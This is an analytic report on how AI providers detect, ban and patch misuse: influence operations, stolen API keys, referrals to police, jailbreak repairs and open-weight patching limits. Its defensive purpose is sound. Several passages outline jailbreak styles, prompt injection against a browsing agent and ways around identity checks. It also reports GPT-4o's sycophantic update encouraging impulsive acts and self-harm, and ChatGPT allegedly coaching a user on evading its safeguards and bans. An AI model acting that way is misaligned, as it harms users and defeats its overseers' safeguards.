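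Anthropic says it disrupted the network before it could build a real audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onward, so at least eleven weeks passed between the burst of articles in September and the ban. The harm was small mainly because few real people responded. Anthropic put the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads from one to six, with six the most serious.

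### Seeing an operation before its audience does

A social network usually discovers an influence operation after its posts are circulating. An AI provider may see the operators planning the campaign, choosing targets and drafting posts, and can sometimes stop them before they publish. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets.

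Providers also see only part of an operation. Anthropic writes that its "visibility into these operations ends once it's live", so it depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies to learn what happened to the text afterwards. It can't see work done on other models either. One consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended the design help but couldn't affect the finished system, because it ran on local models.

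Seeing activity early helps a provider only if it recognises the misuse. The propagandist in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material that a local radio station broadcast daily, and Anthropic needed a tip to find the account.

OpenAI's investigators have worked in the other direction, from a few published posts to the organisation behind them. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 25, 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia. The users asked for social media comments, mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel.

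The investigators followed the promotional posts to the institute's website, which claimed famous scholars as its experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. Of the 36 articles they checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. OpenAI's models had written none of the site's articles, so a search of ChatGPT's logs for them would have found nothing.

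OpenAI banned the accounts after the posts were already online. Most of the posts had few views, but the operation's Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

### What the two companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe who was behind an operation, how they used the model, and what effect they had. Both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which makes those cases easier to compare. Anthropic has also published its work on Clio and the study of 832 accounts, so outsiders know more about its methods. OpenAI (2025) said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

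OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions about how AI helps people who misuse it. In its 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that misusers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that AI lets one person run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. The positions partly agree, since Anthropic also found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique. AI improved in the nearly one year between the two statements, and each company was generalising from cases it had picked.

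OpenAI is often more careful in its claims about harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but warns that the main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and they may have exaggerated to impress their bosses. Such material can still reveal things that no social network would see. For example, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on a campaign against government critics, and those reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

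Anthropic is more forthcoming about its own models' failures. It reports that Claude refused to write one Chinese surveillance report until the user rephrased the request, and that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. These admissions make the reports more credible, although Anthropic still decides which failures to include.

### How much goes undetected

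Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That is sensible for warning other companies, but it makes the cases a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Commercial interests may also affect which cases providers publish. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers campaigns against American data centres and OpenAI itself, although OpenAI says hardly anyone engaged with most of the posts.

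Neither company publishes a miss rate, the share of misuse it fails to detect. A company could estimate one by comparing two separate detection methods. Suppose one method finds 60 operations, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second method caught half of what the first one found, so if the methods are independent, it probably caught about half of all operations, which puts the total at about 100. Together the methods found 80, which leaves about 20 undetected. The true number of undetected operations would probably be higher, because operators who are good at hiding tend to escape both methods. A company could also hire testers to pose as misusers and count how many its investigators catch.

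The nearest published figures come from Clio. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared those ratings with the flags from Anthropic's ordinary classifiers. The two broadly agreed across clusters (r = 0.71), but the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for CV help and for Dungeons & Dragons monster statistics, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes without limits. These figures date from 2024, and they use another model's ratings as the ground truth. They also concern content that is visible in the conversation, which should be easier to catch than a spy posing as a security tester.

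## Whether a ban stops the misuser

Detecting misuse prevents little unless the provider then obstructs the misuser, usually by closing the account. The person can open another, so how much a ban achieves depends mainly on how soon it comes and how hard or expensive it is to replace the account.

### From a warning to a call to the police

Providers can take milder steps before banning a user. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, ChatGPT may warn a user who seeks sexual material involving children, and OpenAI may suspend the account temporarily or, after repeated violations, remove it permanently. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end chats by itself when a user dwells on violence, and that OpenAI may pause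 an account after several such chats.

A provider can also leave an account open but restrict the answers it receives. ChatGPT is meant to answer more cautiously on subjects that people could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI also estimates users' ages and limits what ChatGPT tells those it thinks are minors. An adult mistaken for a minor can regain full access by proving their age through Persona, a verification company.

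OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company bans users for serious violations. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff then read the conversation in context. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

A provider can also send other companies indicators (identifying details such as web domains, email addresses and server addresses). OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk that a user will harm someone else.

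### The price of a new account

A simple model shows why replacement accounts matter so much. Suppose each attempt at misuse succeeds with probability s and, whether or not it succeeds, triggers a ban with probability d. Let P be the chance that the misuser succeeds at least once before losing the account. The first attempt may succeed, which has probability s. Or it may fail without triggering a ban, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − d), and then the misuser is back at the starting point. So

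P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P, which gives P = s / (s + d − sd).

The table uses invented numbers, with s = 0.05 and d = 0.2 unless it says otherwise.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One account | 21% |
| Five accounts, one after another | 69% |
| Five accounts, but after the first ban the provider recognises the person more easily (d = 0.5) | 47% |
| One account, but the ban takes effect 20 attempts after the one that triggered it | 72% |
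| 100 attempts with no bans | Over 99% |

With these numbers, banning a misuser slowly is about as bad as letting them open four free replacement accounts. Linking new accounts to banned ones helps a good deal, but it protects less than a single ban would if nobody could return.

For someone who needs many successes, such as a fraudster, bans are an added expense. An account lasts five attempts on average (1/d) and yields a quarter of a success (s/d), so each success takes four accounts. If a new account costs $20 in phone numbers and payment details, bans add $80 to the cost of each success. That makes a scam that earns $50 per victim unprofitable but hardly affects one that earns $5,000. Someone planning a mass killing would presumably pay much more than $80.

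The model leaves out learning by either side. A banned user may work out what gave the account away and avoid it next time, which lowers d. The provider also learns what the person's activity looks like, which raises d.

### Coming back

Some misusers come back after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia, that OpenAI calls "Stop News". This time its operators had ChatGPT write prompts for videos, apparently to use in other models. In another case, Chinese-speaking hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing and malware also asked it how they might automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went ahead. An influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had links to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

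OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models for different parts of their work. Bans are not always the reason, since someone who writes scripts with one model and makes videos with another may be picking the best tool for each job. Whatever the reason, a person who already uses two services loses less when one closes their account.

These cases show that bans sometimes fail, but not how often. A provider knows that a banned user has returned only if it catches them again, so it can't tell from its records who gave up and who hid better the second time.

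Restrictions on signing up haven't kept out determined groups either. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but it found three operations there, each tied to a state propaganda institution, whose operators had registered using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. When it banned the Bangladeshi propagandist with 29 accounts, it said it expected the operation to try again, and it built detectors for that operation's habits. This is an example of the third row of the table, since an operation can get a new email address more easily than it can change how it works.

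Sharing indicators can extend a ban beyond one service. Anthropic found the fake grassroots posts in Kenya because OpenAI had noticed repeat offenders on its own service and passed on a tip. OpenAI made the A2Z link from Anthropic's published reporting, which it credited for its detail and timeliness. Tips and published reports both depend on another company receiving the information and acting on it, and an indicator such as a domain name loses its value once the operator registers a new one.

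### Someone else's key

Hackers can avoid paying for accounts by stealing a legitimate customer's API key, the code a provider uses to identify which customer a piece of software belongs to. They can then sell the key or use it to run attacks at the customer's expense.

Anthropic describes hackers it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. The hackers stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached.

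In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist had written a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked and rotated among them, so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The campaign tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14.

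In the model, a stolen key lowers d because the misuse is mixed in with a real customer's ordinary requests. It also makes the replacement nearly free. When the provider shuts off the key, the customer loses service too.

Thieves sell stolen keys to brokers, who supply illicit resellers, and the resellers swap in new keys as the old ones run out. Some thieves set up websites offering cheap access to several AI models and infect visitors' devices with malware that collects their login details. If a victim replaces a key that has stopped working, the malware sends the new one to the thief as well.

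However, misusers who buy access on the black market risk being cheated or hacked. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. A banned fraudster who turns to a seller like this may end up with a different model and an infected computer. This is a real disadvantage of being banned, although nobody has measured it.

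Stricter identity checks would make accounts harder to get, but skilled criminals already have ways round them. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, with paid services solving the CAPTCHAs and the identity checks automated. It also sent people to fake verification pages that relayed the real check, and took over the verified session once the victim had completed it.

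The same group failed to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, though it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes in all. A provider can guard a model closely when only a few organisations have access, but not when anyone can sign up to use it.

### Hours and weeks

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how long it usually takes to ban someone after the first misuse. Individual operations vary widely in length. The three weeks and the month on stolen keys compare with the ten days Anthropic spent mapping the Chinese espionage campaign after noticing it, and the eleven weeks or more before it banned the French advertising agency. The typical ban may be much faster, since an account that a provider closed within an hour is rarely worth publishing as a case.

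An attack can take only hours. Anthropic reports that in one of the ShinyHunters cases, the hackers stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first getting in. In another, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban that comes days later is too late to help that victim, but it may prevent an attack on someone else.

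The investigation behind a ban can also help people who have already been attacked. One of the suspected affiliates broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. Such companies may not know about the theft until someone tells them, and they can then change passwords and cancel stolen tokens. Anthropic says it contacted victims, authorities and other companies to limit the damage from these hackers.

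Bans interrupt live operations, but an interruption sets an operator back less if the work is automated. A Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each session could resume where the last one ended. If the group kept copies outside its Claude accounts, it could resume from a new account too. The Bangladeshi propagandist built a program to schedule YouTube videos a month ahead. Banning the Claude accounts wouldn't remove videos already in the queue, so only YouTube could stop those.

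A ban also stops the provider from seeing what the person is doing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user's status reports revealed a much larger operation. If OpenAI had closed the account at the first bad request, it would probably have learned far less. But a provider that keeps an account open to watch it may also be helping its user.

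### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before committing suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier but had not told the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account, and staff banned it in June 2025. They didn't refer it to the police because they saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. The attacker then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

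In this case OpenAI detected the problem and banned the person, who came back anyway. A more effective ban might not have prevented the shooting, since a shooter doesn't need a chatbot. But OpenAI had information that could have helped, and it alone decided whether to give it to the police. Nobody can know whether the police would have stopped the attack if they had received it.

In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* published an account of the attacker's chats. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the account alleges that ChatGPT explained how to get round its own safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, but doesn't describe its sources. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that ChatGPT reportedly gave tips on avoiding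 another ban.

OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company may refer the case, and that the company would refer the June account if it found it now. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Work on the new criteria began several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. O'Leary didn't mention any review of earlier bans under the looser criteria. Such a review might have brought the June account back to someone's attention.

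Canada's AI safety institute has also begun to check OpenAI's work, and by April it had access to all of the company's protocols, the AI minister said in meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge that month. British Columbia has since sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

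A referral in Florida went better. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and he went on to describe plans to kill his former girlfriend. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the county sheriff's office received two months of his messages in May, when he was also threatening her family. Police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

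His lawyer said he owned no guns, so it isn't certain he would have attacked anyone. His former girlfriend had also kept many of the threatening messages he sent her, so evidence existed outside OpenAI's logs. But OpenAI's report started the investigation.

Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI has given no baseline for the number of referrals. By comparison, OpenAI reports on its *Trust & transparency* page that it made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of the year, or about 63,000 a quarter. Anthropic seems to refer people to the police less often. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two voluntary reports within six weeks and notes that the company has published no threshold for making them.

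A company with hundreds of millions of users has reason to be careful about lowering the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 500 million users are planning an attack. A review process that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest would produce 450 correct referrals and about 5,000 false ones. More than nine in ten referrals would send the police to someone harmless. OpenAI hasn't published how many of its 200 referrals led to an arrest or turned out to be false alarms. It has promised its first regular safety report for early 2027, with data on how it detects and responds to such cases.

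## Patching and rollback

Banning a user does nothing about the jailbreak they used. If they have shared it on a forum, other people can keep using it until the provider changes the model or its filters.

### From a report to a repair

Providers find some weaknesses through their own monitoring and learn of others from people who look for them. Companies sometimes pay these people a reward, called a bug bounty. In one such programme, Anthropic gave participants access to unreleased filters and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. In 2026 it opened another programme, for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. Anthropic also writes that government testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, and that the company is using the result to improve its safeguards.

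A paid report of a weakness can be more useful than a suspicious pattern in the logs because it includes the exact prompts. But the provider gets it only if the finder would rather disclose the weakness than use or sell it.

A provider with many jailbreak reports has to decide which to deal with first. Anthropic has published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Staff can raise the rating if they have no quick fix. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, however easy it is to use.

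For example, suppose a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been rated much more serious in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw then, than it would be today, when every security scanner detects it. By this measure, a jailbreak becomes less serious as freely available tools, including open-weight models, improve.

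Once staff have reproduced an attack, they can use a language model to write many variants of it. They then retrain the filter on these variants together with harmless requests, check how many harmless requests the new filter blocks, and switch it on for all users.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a repair made under unusual pressure. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past its filters and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both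 models off for every customer.

Anthropic's tests then suggested that the jailbreak had added little, because every other model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Those models included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, from the open-weight developer Moonshot. Anthropic nevertheless trained the new filter that now blocks nearly all uses of the technique, and restored access on July 1. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 19 days offline are a poor measure of how long the repair took, because Anthropic also needed the government to lift its order.

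### Learning from a single jailbreak

A provider can't wait for hundreds of examples of an attack before repairing a filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first test of how well a defence can learn from a handful of examples.

The researchers tested six known jailbreaks on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each with a filter that checked incoming requests. One jailbreak steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns. Another asks the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. A third puts the request in code. The researchers gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each attack. A language model then used these to write up to 1,000 new prompts per attack, in the same style but with different harmful requests.

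The researchers compared five ways of using this material and tested each on two sets of attacks. One set contained new attacks of the kinds the defence had seen. The other contained altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the defence had seen only simpler codes.

Retraining the filter worked best. After one example of each attack, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of altered ones by 93.6%. Adding all the imitations lowered the share of attacks that the retrained filter let through, across both sets, from about 12% to about 1.3%. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones.

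The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had trained it on requests from the same collection they used for the test. A provider's real customers might therefore have harmless requests refused more often than in the test.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. This is harder when customers have zero data retention, because the provider can't search their past conversations. The experiment also measured how many examples a defence needs, but not how many hours a company needs to find them, retrain the filter and check it. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that someone who knew how the repair worked might design an attack around it.

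After a 93.6% reduction, a persistent attacker could still succeed. An altered attack that worked half the time before the repair would work about 3% of the time afterwards, so the provider still needs to limit attempts or close accounts.

The time a provider takes to notice a jailbreak can matter more than the time it takes to fix it. Suppose people use a jailbreak 200 times a day, and the provider takes ten days to notice it and three more to fix it. By then, people will have used it 2,600 times. Halving the repair time would prevent 300 of those uses, while halving the time to notice would prevent 1,000.

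Rapid patching helps against fraud. It would also hinder an amateur who needs months of help to build a weapon, because the jailbreak would stop working on day 13. But Peng and colleagues advise against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer can directly cause great harm.

Later work has tried to find attacks before anyone uses them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for its user. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act for an attacker. OpenAI trains an automated attacker by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to look for injections that work, so that the company can patch the weaknesses they exploit.

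Anthropic used the older approach to repair Fable 5, a commercial service. Its figure of over 99% covers the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it is more comparable to the 2024 experiment's result for familiar attacks than to its result for altered ones.

### Published repair times

A few repair times for OpenAI's products are public. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and got past the protections on ChatGPT Agent about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI took four days to fix AgentForger, a flaw that let an attacker control a hidden agent by email, from June 4 to June 8. The security company Aurascape found that users could get round safeguards through the temporary virtual machines that ChatGPT ran. It told OpenAI on August 4,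 2025, and OpenAI patched the flaw within two weeks.

These times probably make the industry look faster than it is. Security researchers found all three weaknesses and reported them to OpenAI, and the times are counted from those reports, so they leave out how long each flaw had already existed. Companies also have more reason to publicise a quick repair than a slow one. And each flaw seems to have been at least partly in the software around the model, which engineers can often correct exactly. A jailbreak is harder to fix because it exploits something the model has learned, which no one can remove by rewriting a single line of the weights.

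### Five days with a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a bad update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in a well-documented rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Casper and colleagues note that outside evaluators also found that it encouraged self-harm.

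OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version for everyone. The switch took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The fault came from changes that had each looked like improvements. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

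OpenAI's tests before release missed the sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said that such faults can block a release and that it will add sycophancy tests to its checks.

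Sycophancy harms ordinary users, so the episode provides little evidence about how well a rollback stops people who misuse models deliberately. But the same steps would work if an update accidentally made a model more willing to write malware. OpenAI could take these steps because every conversation ran on its computers. If it had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could not have changed the instructions or weights on other people's machines.

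### Instructions, filters and weights

OpenAI repaired GPT-4o with two kinds of fix in turn, because the quicker one, changing the system prompt, was incomplete. It leaves the fault in the weights, and an unusual request may bring it out again. Anthropic has also prepared several rapid responses to jailbreaks, with different trade-offs.

| What the provider changes | Speed in a public case | Likely side effects | On a downloaded copy |
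|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | GPT-4o: the same day | The fault stays in the weights | The operator writes the prompt |
| Filter | Fable 5: under three weeks for hacking, several weeks for biology | It blocks more harmless requests or misses more harmful ones | The operator decides whether to run it |
| Weights, by restoring an old version | GPT-4o: about 24 hours | Users lose the update's improvements | The operator picks the version |
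| Weights, by further training | Usually the slowest, because the company has to test the whole model again | Unrelated behaviour may change | The operator decides whether to install them |

A provider can also use patches to loosen a safeguard. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost every biology question, including many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that perfecting the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Instead, staff spent several weeks after the launch rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice, retraining it, and checking that it still generally caught dangerous requests. These changes produced the 85% cut in blocked biology requests that the company announced in August.

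An open-weight developer can't start strict and relax later in this way, because users who find a protection too strict will remove it themselves.

### Weaknesses that come back

Patching hosted models also has limits. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers have publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. In computer vision, a decade of research and thousands of papers on making image-recognition systems resist deliberate deception have produced little progress. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks and hopes to find the major ones before malicious users do.

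A patch usually blocks one method of misuse, but the attacker can look for another. The search takes time, and a hosted provider may notice it. However, a patch does not affect someone who has already obtained what they needed from the model.

Updates can also introduce faults, as GPT-4o's did. A provider that can change its model overnight for hundreds of millions of people can also harm all of them that quickly. Someone running an older model locally would not have been affected that weekend. The power to patch is still worth having, because the provider could also reverse its mistake, but it makes careful testing before each update more important.

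### What an open-weight developer can do

When the developer of an open-weight model learns of a weakness, it can publish a corrected version of the weights. Operators, the people and companies running the model, then have to find out about the new version, download it, test it and replace the old one. Concordia AI and Z.AI warn in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nothing guarantees operators will do this.

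The developer can also publish a guard model, a separate filter that checks requests and answers. The framework recommends guard models to prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled misusers, even though anyone with the weights can switch them off. If a flaw appears later, an operator who has spent weeks adapting the main model can also install a new guard without repeating that work.

The 2024 experiment suggests that this could work well for operators who want it. Peng and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 2, a filter that Meta had published for anyone to download. An open-weight developer could retrain such a filter in the same way and publish the result. But it would first need an example of the attack, which it can't collect from conversations on other people's machines. Someone would have to report the attack, or the developer would have to find it in its own tests or on its own hosted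 service.

Finally, the developer can publish a warning. This helps operators who can't update yet but can restrict what their system does. It also reveals to misusers where the weakness is.

### Day 3 and day 30

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users access a model through its developer's service, and another 1,000 run the same model on their own machines. Someone reports a serious jailbreak. On day 3 the developer fixes it for all the hosted users and publishes corrected weights. By day 30, 400 of the local users still have not installed them.

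If the local operators updated at a steady pace, their systems were exposed for a total of about 21,900 days in that first month. All 1,000 were exposed for the first three days, and an average of 700 were exposed over the next 27. The hosted customers were exposed for a total of 3,000 days. After day 30, the local total grows by 400 each day that no one else updates, while the hosted total stays at 3,000.

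Now suppose that 50 of the local operators are deliberate misusers. They have no reason to install a version that refuses more of what they want, so all 50 are among the 400 still exposed on day 30. Their share of the exposed copies rises from 5% at the start to 12.5% by then. If every honest operator eventually updated, 95% of local copies would have the fix, but all 50 misusers would still have a vulnerable copy. The patch hardly matters to them anyway, because someone with the weights can remove the model's refusals and doesn't need a jailbreak.

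On the hosted service, a misuser loses the jailbreak on day 3 along with everyone else.

Patching open weights works best for honest operators who need protection from other people, and it fails when the operator is the attacker. Suppose a bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers to answer customers' questions, and an outsider finds a prompt that makes it reveal account details. The bank wants this fixed, and a corrected version or a new guard model may fix it.

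It is unclear whether 60% after a month is realistic, because the framework doesn't give adoption figures and download counts are a poor substitute. The millions of monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b include repeat downloads and downloads by people who never use the model, and they don't show who has deleted an older version. Operators may also have good reasons not to update a system that works. The rate could be much higher where a few large third-party hosts serve most users, since each host can update its whole service at once.

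### Fixing the copies of copies

Many people run a derivative of the original weights, so correcting the original doesn't fix their copies. The derivative's maker has to repeat the changes on the corrected weights and publish the result, and users then have to install it. A hobbyist who published a derivative a year ago may have lost interest. GLM-5.3 has 37 listed compressed versions, so a single correction would mean making 37 new files.

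The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that when many applications rely on a few open models, an unresolved flaw can cause those applications to fail in similar ways. For example, a hospital's assistant and a retailer's chatbot from different companies might be vulnerable to the same attack because they use the same weights.

The correction may not even survive in new models adapted from the corrected one. The framework cites research in which training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. A careful company could install the corrected version, adapt it to its own documents, and weaken the correction without knowing. To find out, it would have to repeat its safety tests on the adapted model.

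### Why software patches work better

The comparison with open-source software works well for flaws that users want fixed. According to the framework, outside scrutiny can reveal bias and security flaws sooner, if people have the skills and coordination to act on them. If researchers find that a popular model has a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave), almost everyone running it will want a clean version.

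Anthropic notes that even in ordinary software, attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by reading a public report or studying the patch. Security specialists have long thought disclosure worthwhile anyway, because it helps defenders more than attackers. A company running a vulnerable web server wants to keep attackers out, so a warning usually prompts it to update.

That reasoning doesn't apply to jailbreaks that help the person running the model. Publishing the details lets honest operators protect their services, but it also teaches people who want to misuse the model a technique that keeps working on every old copy. A hosted provider can avoid much of this problem by fixing its service before publishing the details. An open-weight developer has to release the fix before anyone can install it, and people can then compare the two versions to look for what changed.

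A model update is also more work to adopt than most software patches. A programmer can often fix a security flaw by changing a few lines, and the rest of the program behaves as before. Fixing a model through further training can change its answers to unrelated questions, so careful operators have to test the new version on every task they use it for. Even operators who want the fix therefore have a reason to delay it.

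## Whether misusers choose local models

A patch to a hosted service doesn't affect misusers who run their own copy of the model, so it matters how many do. Nobody knows the number. Some misusers have clearly moved to models they run themselves, especially people who make sexual images of children. Others still use hosted models, where the provider can expose them, including state-backed spies who could afford to run almost any model themselves.

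### Why most reported cases are hosted

Local misuse seldom enters the record, since no provider has logs of it, and this can distort the picture a great deal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 misusers use hosted models and providers catch half of them. The other 200 run local models, and outsiders notice 2% of them. The published cases cover 400 hosted misusers and 4 local ones, so hosted models account for 99% of the cases but only 80% of the misusers. The table keeps these detection rates and changes only how many misusers choose each type of model.

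| Misusers on hosted models | Misusers on local models | Hosted cases reported | Local cases reported | Hosted share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 400 | 4 | 99% |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 10 | 96% |
| 200 | 800 | 100 | 16 | 86% |

Even if four in five misusers were using local models, 86% of the reported cases would still involve hosted models. Total reports would fall from 404 to 116 although all 1,000 people were still active, and a provider could easily mistake the drop for proof that its bans were working.

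The 2% is a guess, and the real figure surely varies by type of harm. A propagandist has to publish something, which outsiders may notice, while someone who only asks questions of a model on their own laptop may leave no trace. Provider reports can therefore show that a particular group used a hosted model, but not what share of misusers do. Evidence that can turn up wherever the model ran, such as published articles or the files on a hacker's computer, is more useful for estimating that share.

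### Images and propaganda

Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example of misuse that has moved to local models. Casper and colleagues found that most of these images come from modified open-weight models. Investigators can study the images once they circulate, whatever service or machine produced them, so this finding should be less affected by the bias in providers' logs.

These offenders have strong reasons to run a model themselves. An old image model is still adequate for their purpose, whereas a hosted service would probably block the request and might report the user to the authorities. OpenAI's many reports to the American clearing house suggest that plenty of people still bring such material or requests to a hosted service.

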